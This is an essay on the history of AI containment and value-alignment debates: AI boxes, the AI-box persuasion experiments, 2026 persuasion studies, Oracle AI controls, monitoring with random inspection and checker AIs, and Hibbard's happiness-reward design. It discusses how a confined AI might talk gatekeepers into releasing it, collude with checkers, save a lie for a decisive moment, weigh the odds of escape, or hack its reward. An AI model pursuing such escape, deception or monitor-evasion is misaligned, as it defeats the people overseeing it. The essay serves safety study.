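Nobody has yet shown how to check that an AI has the goals its designers intended. Containment is meant to protect people even if the AI has other goals. Operators isolate the AI physically and digitally, in what people on the lists called an AI box, and communicate with it through a narrow channel such as a text terminal.

### The case for a box

Many people on the extropians list assumed that an AI would break out of any containment. In December 1998, more than a year before he helped found the Singularity Institute, Brian Atkins called this "a little far-fetched". He described a company that keeps its AI in a physically secure room, with no connection to other computers and very strict rules for the staff who handle it. He thought these measures should contain the AI, barring some wild discovery in physics.

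James Rogers made a fuller case on 2 October 2000. He complained that most AI researchers thought about development and hardly at all about deployment, which he considered grossly negligent. He wanted them to plan a deployment like a military operation, with many contingency plans. He was not convinced that controlled growth was impossible, since an AI has to obey the same physics and mathematics as everyone else. If the AI was ready before the contingency plans, its makers could put hard limits on its resources until the plans were ready too. He thought a constrained AI would still be very useful, and hoped it would earn enough money to start moving people off the Earth before anyone released an unconstrained one.

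His plan doesn't require anyone to work out human values first, which is probably the main attraction of a box. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, makes the same point about politics. Communists, libertarians and religious groups would each want to give an independent AI most of their own values. But they could all agree that a safe boxed AI stays in the box and answers questions accurately.

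A box also gives people time for testing. Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of having dangerous goals, and a year of tests would reveal them half the time. If its makers test it before release and scrap it when they find a problem, they cut the chance of releasing a dangerous AI to 5 per cent, and the box only has to hold for the year. The box also limits the damage from honest mistakes during that time. An AI that wrongly believes all surgery is harmful can give bad advice from inside the box, but it can't close hospitals.

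### Leitl's objection

Eugene Leitl had criticized this kind of plan on 7 September 2000, a few weeks before Rogers wrote. He said that any AI on the global network is one step from being entirely uncontained, and that a really smart AI that deals with people, even offline, is "one or two steps away from being free".

Leitl compared a confined AI to a prisoner who works in a salt mine and will vanish and start a devastating civil war if he touches a grain of salt. The guards could perhaps keep him away from salt, but then he couldn't work in the mine, and there would be no reason to keep such a dangerous prisoner. Leitl also asked what would happen if the guards didn't know what salt would do, and if many prisons held men like him. If 100 laboratories each have a 2 per cent chance of an escape, the chance of at least one escape is about 87 per cent.

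Leitl identified a real conflict, because an AI is useful mainly through the same contact that lets it influence people. But he didn't say how hard the one or two steps are. Most prisoners stay in prison even though they meet visitors and guards every day.

Dan Fabulich, replying to Rogers, expected the AI to eventually persuade people to let it out, especially if its arguments reached a wider and perhaps more easily manipulated public. He found it hard to imagine a liberal democracy keeping an AI locked up while it begged for a little monitored access, such as a web browser. Its makers could forbid it to communicate at all, but he thought it would then be no more useful than "a giant space heater".

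Billy Brown had raised a similar problem with Atkins in 1998. Brown asked what the company would do with its sealed AI. If the AI wrote programs that no human could understand and the company ran them elsewhere, or if people followed its political advice, it would already be influencing the world outside the vault. He accepted that people might get something useful from an AI only somewhat more intelligent than they were, but he thought anything from a superintelligence would be a trap.

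Brown's exception makes containment a question of degree. People can at least partly check the work of a slightly superior AI, and can often verify an answer they couldn't have found themselves. The same box becomes less useful as the AI's answers become harder to check.

Developers have mostly chosen usefulness over confinement. They routinely connect their models to networks and let the public use them. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model with internet access attacked a real software project.

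### When to let it out

In June 2001, people on SL4 discussed a stricter arrangement in which a visitor would talk to the AI for thirty minutes, with no key to the box but with a gun to use on its processor. One member answered that keeping an AI in a box is easy if nobody ever means to let it out. A useful box also has to allow a safe release, and somebody has to decide when to let the AI out.

He told a story in which the AI never asks to leave. The first visitor gets stock tips that make him a billionaire, and the second gets advice that saves her marriage. Others get a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, spiritual insights that comfort thousands of people, and the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia. Soon the billionaire offers five billion dollars to have the AI run a fund, the mathematician wants to correspond with it, and a crowd holds a vigil on the lawn. Even if the operators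 refuse all of them, their board of directors or the government may give in.

Every visitor in the story has a good reason to want the AI released, so the AI needs no mysterious control over anyone's mind. But an AI with bad intentions could have given the visitors the same help, so their visits create pressure for a release without providing much evidence that it would be safe. The SL4 member concluded that designers should make the AI Friendly in the first place. That would be best, but his story also suggests the more modest remedy of setting the conditions for release before anyone has talked to the AI and leaving the decision to people who don't profit from it.

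### The AI-box experiments

Others on the lists were sure that they themselves would keep the box shut. In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) summarised the usual argument as a conversation. One person wants to keep the AI in sealed hardware until its programmers are convinced that it is safe. The other says this might work for an AI less intelligent than humans, but a transhuman AI (one more intelligent than any human) would make the first person want to let it out. The first person can't imagine anything it could say that would do this.

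To test this, Yudkowsky played the AI in a private online chat, and someone who held the first person's view played the gatekeeper. They had to talk for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper if he hadn't let the AI out by the end. Nathan Russell played in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean played in July with $20 at stake. Both let the AI out, McFadzean after around four hours.

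The two players had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and the minimum time. Afterwards Yudkowsky wrote a full protocol, which he said he had followed voluntarily in both rounds:

- The person playing the AI may not offer the gatekeeper any real-world reward or make any real-world threat.
- The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking him into typing the words doesn't count, and neither does getting him to accept a gift that a real AI could use to escape.
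- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but he may resist however he likes, including by refusing to be convinced or dropping out of character.
- The person playing the AI decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs, so if he supplies a cure for cancer, the cure works.
- Neither player may ever reveal what they said without the other's consent.

Michael Wiik, another list member, thought the exercise was ridiculous because the person playing the AI could lie about following the rules. Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper makes the final decision on what breaks the rules and has to announce the release himself. He added that if the person playing the AI can get the gatekeeper to consent to a breach, that "shows something in itself".

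The secrecy made people more curious. Yudkowsky said he withheld the transcripts because he didn't want people to read one and decide that they wouldn't have been convinced. His worry is fair, since an argument aimed at one person may look weak to everyone else. But without the transcripts, nobody can check what persuaded Russell and McFadzean. A gatekeeper might, for example, give in because he thinks a well-publicised defeat would make people take AI risk more seriously, a reason that a real gatekeeper wouldn't have. The protocol forbids the player acting as the AI to offer that reason, but the gatekeeper could think of it himself. Hal Finney suggested questioning gatekeepers in public beforehand, so that others could see how firmly they meant to refuse.

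Yudkowsky later described three more rounds in the essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*. People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars, in one case $5,000, if he could persuade them. He checked that they could afford to lose the money, then won the first round and lost the next two. He stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. He has said only that he used no special trick and "just did it the hard way".

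If the reported results are accurate, they refute the claim that a determined person can always keep refusing, but they don't show how often people would give in. Three releases in five rounds would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent even if the gatekeepers were a random sample, which they were not. Yudkowsky played the early rounds against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded. The later players seemed to him merely curious, and they stood to lose far more money. Either difference, or chance, could explain why he began to lose.

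The rounds are even weaker evidence about actual AIs. A real gatekeeper would be risking much more than $20, which should make him more careful. But a real AI could offer him real benefits, such as a cure for his daughter's illness, which the protocol bars the human player from doing. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Later players have had mixed experiences with the game. Tuxedage reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, and then wrote a different set of rules.

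Colin Hales raised a further doubt in 2002. He thought that an AI could never have been confined in the first place if it understood its gatekeeper well enough to argue its way out. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, though he expected people to propose a larger box, or to train the AI outside the box and then put it in. Developers of language models already do the training outside the box, using enormous amounts of human writing, so such a model would know a great deal about people before it met its gatekeeper.

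### Measuring persuasion

In 2002, the claim that an AI would be more persuasive than Yudkowsky was only a guess. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence. Its four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, compared leading AI models with human persuaders who had strong incentives to win.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a persuader, usually for about 15 minutes, without being told whether it was a person or an AI, and rated the proposal again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The effects below are relative to a chat about a non-political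 topic.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

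Limiting how much and how fast the AI could write made it less persuasive, which is the most useful result for anyone designing a box. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. A narrow channel therefore reduces an AI's persuasive power, but only to about the level of a very good human. That may still be enough to escape, since Yudkowsky was a human typing at human speed when he persuaded gatekeepers to let him out.

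Accuracy mattered much less than the number of claims. People mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so a gatekeeper who relies on spotting lies may be overconfident.

The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. This suggests making gatekeepers wait a few months before acting on a decision to release an AI, and keeping them away from it while they wait. That wouldn't help if a gatekeeper could release the AI during the conversation.

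Shifting someone's view on a policy question by a few points is still far from persuading a gatekeeper to let an AI out of its box. The people in these experiments had made no commitment to resist, had no training and risked almost nothing by changing their minds. A gatekeeper would also know that he was talking to an AI, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

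A persuader also needs an opportunity. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. For some, it argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

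The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts equal about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively, and the first is too small to distinguish from zero. One reason for the small covert effect is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was meant to persuade never saw the subject, even after the researchers added features to the platform to encourage economic topics.

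Lack of exposure doesn't explain the whole difference. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for it, the estimated effect on people who received the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert mentions had a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open condition. People also noticed something, since they rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

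The AI-box game resembles the open conversation, because the gatekeeper has to listen for two hours to an AI that talks about its release. An engineer who asks a confined AI only about chip designs is closer to the covert condition, so it seems sensible to restrict what a confined AI may discuss as well as how much it may write. But the evidence is limited, because the researchers told the chatbot to be subtle, the subject was a policy on which few Americans have firm views, and participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive information.

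Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no sign that the strong persuasive effects seen in studies had carried over to the real world. This is somewhat reassuring about elections, but less so about confinement, because an AI with one gatekeeper only has to persuade that person.

### An AI that only answers questions

The Future of Humanity Institute's paper on Oracle AI, meaning an AI that only answers questions, accepts most of the case against relying on a box. It cites Yudkowsky's three wins in five attempts and expects a real Oracle to be far more skilled, like a committee of very persuasive people who think fast and work together perfectly. Such an Oracle could also become so important to the economy that nobody would dare to switch it off. But the paper still considers boxes useful, because physical isolation would leave persuasion and trickery as the Oracle's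 only ways out, and operators can add other controls.

Some of those controls limit what the Oracle can do or say. The paper favours simple physical barriers over sophisticated ones, and it suggests resetting the Oracle after every run to prevent some kinds of long-term plan. Operators could also restrict it to answering "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Each such answer carries at most about 1.6 bits of information, while a probability given to three digits carries about ten. The Oracle would therefore need at least seven of these answers to convey as much as one such probability, and it would take much longer to persuade anyone. But even short, truthful answers can push people in a particular direction, depending on which questions they ask. Accurate answers alone therefore don't make an Oracle safe, which weakens the claim that everyone could agree on what a safe Oracle does.

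Other controls are meant to catch an Oracle that misbehaves. If people ask only questions they could eventually solve themselves, they can check a thousand of its answers, chosen at random after it has replied. An Oracle that lies 1 per cent of the time would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing. One that lies 0.1 per cent of the time would pass 37 per cent of the time, and one that is saving a single lie for an important occasion would almost certainly pass. Operators could also put the same question to several Oracles that can't communicate, since a lie would work only if they all happened to tell the same one. Leaving tempting resources where the Oracle is forbidden to take them is less promising, according to the paper, because it may expose a young AI but a superintelligent one would recognise the trap.

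*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two further ideas. The first is to encrypt an AI so that its answers are encrypted too, and only someone with the key can read them. The second is to give the AI only negative rewards. In one mathematical model of an ideal agent, being switched off counts as a reward of zero, so an agent that expects rewards between −1 and 0 at every step would prefer to stop existing. It might then destroy itself once it was intelligent enough to work out how, which would act as a tripwire. This safeguard is odd because it gives the AI a reason to end its existence but no reason to behave well until then.

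The Future of Humanity Institute's paper argues that the Oracle's motives offer the most room for improvement. It adds that training an AI to behave safely through rewards is much easier than writing down the goals that would make it safe, but that interpreting the results of training is much harder than checking whether an AI is following written goals. If developers solved the problem of motives completely, they would have a Friendly AI and would not need the box.

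*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) assumes that the physical box is perfect, that the Oracle values escape above everything else, and that at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead someone to release it. It then proposes two designs intended to be safe and useful even under these assumptions. This applies Yudkowsky's idea of a conservative assumption to the contents of the answers instead of the physical box.

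### Limiting an AI's options before superintelligence

In an essay from his series on how to solve the alignment problem, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats containment as one way of restricting an AI's options for going rogue, alongside limits on its abilities and oversight of its actions. He thinks the main difficulty is that an advanced AI might use strategies that people couldn't have thought of beforehand or wouldn't recognise while they were happening.

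Carlsmith thinks restrictions are most promising for AIs that are not yet superintelligent. Their strategies are more limited, and if people can at least detect all of those strategies, this difficulty goes away. Such AIs could still do a great deal of useful work, including on controlling their successors. He thinks developers will probably also need a mature science of shaping AIs' motivations by the time anyone builds a full superintelligence. His view is close to Brown's from 1998, but he gives the weaker AIs a much more important role.

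Even with weaker AIs, people may not be able to check everything. If they inspect a random tenth of an AI's actions and it needs only three bad actions to succeed, they have about a 73 per cent chance of inspecting none of the three. They may also find a bad action too late to stop its effects. Other AIs could do much of the checking quickly and cheaply, but they might deliberately let bad actions through. Developers can test for this by slipping in known bad outputs and seeing whether the checkers flag them. Carlsmith considers this useful, but he thinks it would be extremely risky to rely on untrusted AIs to oversee a superintelligence, because it might cooperate with them in ways people can't detect.

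A barrier can help even if it might fail, because an AI may decide that it isn't worth trying to get past. Suppose an AI values a successful escape at 100, a failed one at −20 and continued cooperation at 30. With a 60 per cent chance of success, trying to escape is worth 52, so it tries. If better security lowers the chance to 30 per cent, trying is worth only 16, and it cooperates. Developers could also make cooperation more attractive, for example by offering the AI something it wants. If cooperation were worth 60, the AI would cooperate even with a 60 per cent chance of escaping. Both measures depend on what the AI values, though. An AI that gets nothing from cooperating and doesn't mind failing would try to escape at any odds above zero.

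## Learned values, public oversight and gradual development

Some people who took the danger of advanced AI seriously rejected the Singularity Institute's answer to it. Bill Hibbard wanted machines to learn what makes people happy, and he wanted governments to require this design. Ben Goertzel thought people would learn how to make AI safe by building and teaching early versions. Both plans depend on people having time to notice mistakes and correct them while they still can.

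### Happiness as the reward

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that laws like Asimov's are always ambiguous and that applying them takes judgement. He worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in the laws governing its behavior".

Hibbard proposed to shape the machine's values instead. Researchers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into a more intelligent machine, so that it gets a reward when people are happy and a penalty when they aren't. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to do whatever earns the most reward. The machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness and count those predictions as rewards. Hibbard wanted it to have no values that served its own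 interests, because people could not follow its thinking well enough to resolve a conflict between its interests and theirs.

He saw that a simple measure of happiness could reward terrible behaviour. Suppose nine people rate their happiness at 8 out of 10 and a tenth person rates theirs at 2. The average is 7.4, and a machine could raise it to 8 by killing the tenth person. Three years later, in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, Hibbard suggested that the machine might keep counting people after they die, at the lowest possible value. If that value is zero, the killing lowers the average to 7.2. But this seems to give the machine a reason to prevent births unless it could also prevent deaths, because everyone who is born and later dies would pull the average down for ever.

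The later paper also gives heavy weight to long-term happiness. Suppose someone's happiness would stay at 5 for ten years, but a drug would raise it to 10 for the first year and lower it to 2 for the other nine. A machine that counts each year half as much as the one before scores the ten years at about 12 with the drug and 10 without it, so it supplies the drug. If it counts each year 95 per cent as much as the one before, the scores are about 24 and 40, and it doesn't supply the drug.

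The biggest change was to the recogniser, the part of the machine that identifies humans and whether they are happy. In 2001 Hibbard wanted it never to change after training. By 2004 he wanted it to keep learning as the world changed, with its own reward when people agreed with its judgements. A second process would learn how to act, rewarded by the happiness the recogniser reported.

### Undefined terms and missing politics

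In his May 2003 critique, Hibbard complained that the Institute's guidelines for Friendly AI relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without a rigorous standard for applying them, and that a wealthy organisation could therefore define them to suit itself.

*Creating Friendly AI* defined Friendliness partly by what human minds have in common, which an AI could work out only after getting to know most people very well. Hibbard thought this would take superintelligence, and he saw a gap before that point, when the guidelines left the programmers to choose the values that would guide the AI's learning. He also thought the Institute relied too much on Bayesian reasoning (revising probabilities as evidence comes in) and too little on reinforcement learning.

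Yudkowsky conceded much of this. He called his book "confessedly incomplete" and agreed that a finished theory would have to specify how to teach the AI. He did not want a young Friendly AI to act in the real world at all. If it had to, he thought it might as well follow its programmer's instructions, perhaps with the power to veto them.

Yudkowsky rejected Hibbard's complaint about politics. Hibbard feared that an AI's owners would choose selfish values, while Yudkowsky feared that people would aim for one set of values and get another by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI any set of values would also know how to make those values represent humanity, and would hardly use that skill for something "so small and mean". He said people without this knowledge were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide" if they fought over an AI's values.

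An owner who can't control an AI's values gains nothing by choosing them. But the claim about character is much weaker, because technical skill doesn't reliably come with generosity, and the people with the skill may not be the ones who decide. In his 2005 critique, Hibbard gave the example of George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. By Hibbard's account, the US government took over the work and threatened Davida with prison if he continued or publicised it.

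Hibbard also told Yudkowsky that designers should control an AI's values but leave its thinking alone, except to make sure the thinking is accurate. He expected an AI's simple measures of happiness to develop like a baby's love for its mother. A baby first loves its mother because of simple things like warmth, milk and smiles, and later connects them to a rich understanding of her.

### A galaxy of tiny smiling faces

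In 2006 they argued over whether this would happen. Yudkowsky's draft chapter quoted the 2001 proposal and asked whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. He compared the AI to a neural network in a story about the US Army trying to spot camouflaged tanks. He later told the story in full in *Magical Categories*, adding that he had never found its source and that it might not be true. In the story, researchers trained the network on 100 photographs, and it classified another 100 without error. On the Pentagon's own photographs it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

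Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky was assuming an absurdly poor version of his idea. He wrote that machines would read faces more accurately than people do by the time anyone could build a superintelligence. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called it contradictory to imagine an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky agreed that the AI could tell them apart, as even an ordinary neural network could. But he argued that finding some difference between two pictures isn't enough to classify them as the trainers would. The machine also has to identify which differences matter to the trainers, and the pictures alone don't show that.

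Training examples can leave open how a learner will classify everything else. A black-and-white picture two pixels wide and two pixels high can take 16 forms, and there are 65,536 ways to sort those forms into smiles and non-smiles. If a trainer labels ten of the forms, 64 of those ways still fit the labels. Which one the learner adopts depends on its built-in preference for some patterns over others. A larger learner with the same preference will adopt the same one, which is why Yudkowsky said that computing power would not solve the problem.

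Yudkowsky also explained why the trainers might never correct the mistake. A young AI can't make molecular faces, so nobody thinks to teach it that they don't count. Once it can make them, it can make so many that they outweigh the trainers' frowns.

Hibbard replied to Yudkowsky that people agree very widely about what is human and rely on that agreement to understand one another. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify things as they do. Hibbard expected greater intelligence to correct the machine's classification errors, while Yudkowsky expected it to make the machine better at pursuing the wrong goal.

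Hibbard also asked Yudkowsky to choose a harder case, in which the AI would recognise people and their emotions as well as any human, keep relearning how to do so, and gain nothing by increasing the number of people. Yudkowsky thought these changes missed the problem, and said he saw no important difference between the 2001 and 2004 designs.

### Knowing what people mean

Each of them seems right about a different part of the machine. In the 2001 design, the part that plans can become more intelligent while the recogniser stays fixed. Suppose the recogniser scores a delighted person at 0.90 and a tiny sculpted face at 0.95, because the sculpture has exactly the features the recogniser responds to. The planner may predict correctly that the sculptures would horrify its designers. But its reward doesn't depend on what they meant, so it makes the sculptures anyway, and greater intelligence helps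 it make more. Averaging the scores instead of adding them doesn't help, because the sculptures raise the average too.

The 2004 design is better than Yudkowsky acknowledged. When the first sculptures appear, people can say they aren't human, and the recogniser is rewarded for learning to agree. However, the planner is still rewarded according to the recogniser's reports, so it has an incentive to hide the sculptures or influence what people say about them. The design also takes corrections from anything it currently recognises as human, so nine billion talking dolls that fooled the recogniser could outvote eight billion people. Yudkowsky made a similar objection, that the AI would mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!"

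Yudkowsky added that even a perfect concept of a human smile would not be enough, since a powerful AI could fix people's faces in a permanent smile. Hibbard had answered an earlier version of this objection in 2003, when he told Yudkowsky that an intelligent mind would connect happiness with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work. Hibbard said he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

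The example shows that a person can start with simple rewards and come to care about someone. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone is enough, since humans may also have evolved other motives that help. Hibbard would reject the doll because he cares about his wife as well as the sound. The dispute is about whether the AI would come to care about anything besides its measure.

In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Hibbard argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser generally agreed, but replied that "capability does not imply motivation". A swindler, for example, may understand very well what his victims want without wanting to give it to them.

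Hibbard also compared learning values to learning language. Linguists had spent generations writing down the rules of language, but programs built on those rules worked poorly, and programs that learned statistically from human writing did better. He expected that values, too, would be better learned than written as rules. Today's language models learn from human writing, and they can readily explain why a galaxy of molecular smiley faces would not make anyone happy. This is good evidence for his view that machines can learn what people mean. It is weaker evidence that they will be motivated to act accordingly, since current models sometimes engage in reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure without doing what its designers intended.

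Hibbard also argued, more modestly, that any reasonable way of combining people's values would rank human extinction close to the worst possible outcome, so an AI could get many details wrong without killing everyone. Muehlhauser replied that some people would prefer extinction to continued suffering, and that designers would still have to specify what counts as a human. He also listed bad futures in which people survive, such as one where AIs keep them in zoos. Hibbard's argument is reasonable for an AI whose goals come from human values, but it doesn't show how to build one. Hibbard said he had no proof and attributed the disagreement to different intuitions.

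### One enforceable rule

Hibbard worried more about an AI that understands its wealthy owners' values accurately and serves only them. In May 2003 he had set out three choices for governments: ban AI, leave it alone or regulate it. He thought a ban was impossible, because people would want the wealth that AI creates, and that unregulated AI was almost certain to be unsafe. He answered the objection that regulation would only hold back law-abiding projects by arguing that outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, while a government could fund a safe project far larger than theirs.

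Yudkowsky replied by challenging Hibbard to name one rule, specific enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if a government tried to do so. He said every advocate of regulation so far had failed this challenge.

On 29 May, Hibbard sent Yudkowsky draft rules for any learning system capable of at least 10<sup>15</sup> mathematical operations a second, a figure he offered as a guess. Such a system could have only human happiness as its initial source of reward, and experts in human behaviour would have to train it to recognise that happiness. Harmless programs above the limit could be exempted on application.

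He offered two ways to enforce the rule. Under the stricter one, only a government project could build such systems, as with nuclear weapons in the Manhattan Project. Powerful chips would detect when someone was using them in large clusters, and would stop working without an inspection certificate. Police would recruit informers, and treaties would set up international inspections. The less strict version would also license private projects, with inspectors on their design teams and the burden of proof on the designers.

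Yudkowsky answered that quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy Hibbard's rule, and that the AI would appear to work until it was powerful enough to replace people with the mannequins. He said he would prohibit Hibbard's design if he were inclined to pass regulations. Hibbard replied that prohibiting reinforcement learning would make AI safe only by eliminating intelligence.

If Yudkowsky was right, the rule would have forced every large project to adopt a fatal design. That is a strong objection to what the rule requires, but not to the enforcement plan, because governments could use chip controls, licences and inspectors to enforce a different rule or a complete ban. Goertzel writes in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* that Yudkowsky has spent much of the time since then working out how to stop people from building such AI. A worldwide stop would need roughly this kind of enforcement.

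The number in the draft is now out of date, since a single advanced AI chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second. Hibbard had expected that something might upset his plan, such as a project that reached human-level intelligence with only 10<sup>11</sup> operations a second.

Hibbard (2006), in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asked whether the Institute meant to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he wanted to know who other than a government could enforce a friendly design. Yudkowsky had said in 2003 that there was no chance of successfully forcing Friendly AI on someone who opposed it. That left the Institute relying on persuasion or on building AI first, and Hibbard found it hard to imagine the Institute beating Google, IBM or the US Department of Defense.

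### How much time there is to learn

Goertzel saw the speed of takeoff as the main issue between Hibbard and Yudkowsky. He thought that a soft takeoff, in which AI improves gradually, would leave time for regulation, peer review and the other safeguards that interested Hibbard. He considered the Institute's ideas more relevant to a hard takeoff. He expected a "semi-hard" one, which he did not find very reassuring. Hibbard expected years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, partly because good judgement takes a lot of experience to acquire.

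In his more recent essay, Goertzel argues that people have to interact with early AI systems as the systems grow and learn, much as parents raise children, because analysing an AI in isolation can't settle how it will behave. He thinks the results will depend on the AI's architecture, who controls it and the first jobs people give it. He would rather it learned from work in education and healthcare than from maximising a company's profits, and he wants thousands or millions of people to share in governing it.

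Goertzel also believes that intelligence and good values tend to go together. He points out that mammals are both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that training can influence how language models behave. The comparison with reptiles is weak evidence, because mammals also nurse their young, which would favour compassion whatever their intelligence. The evidence from language models supports his case for learning by experiment, but it doesn't show that intelligence brings good values, because trainers could use the same methods to instil bad ones.

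An example with invented numbers shows why speed matters so much. Suppose an AI has a 50 per cent chance of starting with a serious flaw in its values. Every three months its developers run tests that have a 20 per cent chance of finding the flaw if it is there, and they fix whatever they find. The last column assumes that one flaw in five can't show up until the AI is too powerful to correct.

| Length of takeoff | Rounds of tests | Chance that a flaw remains, if tests can find any flaw | Chance that a flaw remains, if one in five is hidden |
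|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| One year | 4 | 20% | 26% |
| Five years | 20 | 0.6% | 10% |

In a three-week takeoff, the developers depend entirely on what they got right beforehand. For Yudkowsky, that was mainly how the AI accepts corrections, and for Hibbard it was the recogniser and the rewards. Goertzel's approach suffers most because it relies on what people learn as the AI develops. If the takeoff lasted five years, all three approaches could survive many early mistakes.

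But extra time does little about hidden flaws such as the molecular faces. Gradual development would help if weaker AIs showed the same flaw in a milder form. For example, an AI that can't yet build faces might flatter its users or tell them comforting lies to make them smile, and its developers could take that as a warning. This wouldn't work with an AI that understood the tests and behaved well until it no longer had to.

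Hibbard's plan also needs enough time for governments to pass and enforce laws. He thought regulating early experiments would be counterproductive, and he expected little public demand for rules until machines showed real intelligence. If a government then needs three years to pass a law and hire inspectors, the law could do some good in the last two years of a five-year takeoff, but it would come too late for a one-year takeoff.

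## Do written rules always leave loopholes?

Hibbard feared an AI that would look for loopholes like a lawyer whose client wants to get around the law. But an AI can end up using a loophole without wanting to get around its rules.

### Malice, incomprehension and search

The old stories that Yudkowsky blamed for the adversarial attitude have two kinds of servant, the resentful devil and the golem that doesn't understand its orders. *AIs as Modern Genies*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, treats both golems and genies as creatures that grant a wish exactly as worded. But the difference between a golem and a devil matters to a designer, because more careful wording might be enough for a golem but won't stop a devil, which will look for another bad reading.

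In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky called the fear that an AI would exploit loopholes the Devil's Contract problem, and he considered such scenarios "mostly anthropomorphic". He discussed the appeal of a rule that no AI may ever kill a human. Some exceptions seem reasonable, perhaps for a doctor who gives a lethal injection to a dying patient who has asked for one, but people fear that an AI would misuse any exception they wrote down. Yudkowsky pointed out that the story of an AI destroying humanity to prove the Riemann hypothesis alarms people only because they all know that doing so is unfriendly. He thought that designers might not have to compromise on the design if they could build an AI that fully understood how people make that judgement.

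Understanding is not always enough, because a search can find a loophole without malice or confusion. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined an Outcome Pump, a machine that keeps resetting time until the future fits a specification. Someone uses it to get their elderly mother out of a burning building. As a safeguard, the machine gives a huge negative value to any future in which the user presses its Regret Button. The user starts to reach for the button, but a burning beam falls and kills them first, and that future scores very well because nobody pressed the button.

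The machine has no mind, so it can't resent the user or misunderstand them. Its makers used the button press as a sign of regret, and the machine avoided outcomes in which the button was pressed, whether or not the user would regret them. Any program that searches for high scores can go wrong in the same way, because it generates options, scores them and keeps the best without having to compare the score with what its designers meant.

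### The nearest unblocked strategy

When a search settles on a bad plan, designers often achieve little by forbidding that plan, though this is the obvious remedy. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky wrote for, explains why.

Suppose an agent gives every plan *x* a value *U*(*x*) and carries out *X*, the plan with the highest value. Its designers dislike *X*, so they describe a class of bad plans that includes it and subtract a penalty *P*(*x*) from the value of every plan in the class. The agent now maximises *U*(*x*) − *P*(*x*). If the penalty is large enough, it switches to *X′*, the best plan just outside the class.

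*X′* need not be any better for people than *X*. It will often resemble *X*, because similar plans tend to have a high value for the same reasons.

Arbital's example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. It tells jokes and takes out the rubbish until it becomes capable enough to think of giving people heroin. With invented values, two rounds of patching might go like this:

| Plan | Original value | After the first penalty | After the second penalty |
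|---|---|---|---|
| Give people heroin | **90** | −10 | −10 |
| Give people cocaine | 88 | **88** | −12 |
| Pay others to give people heroin | 85 | 85 | **85** |
| Tell jokes and take out the rubbish | 20 | 20 | 20 |

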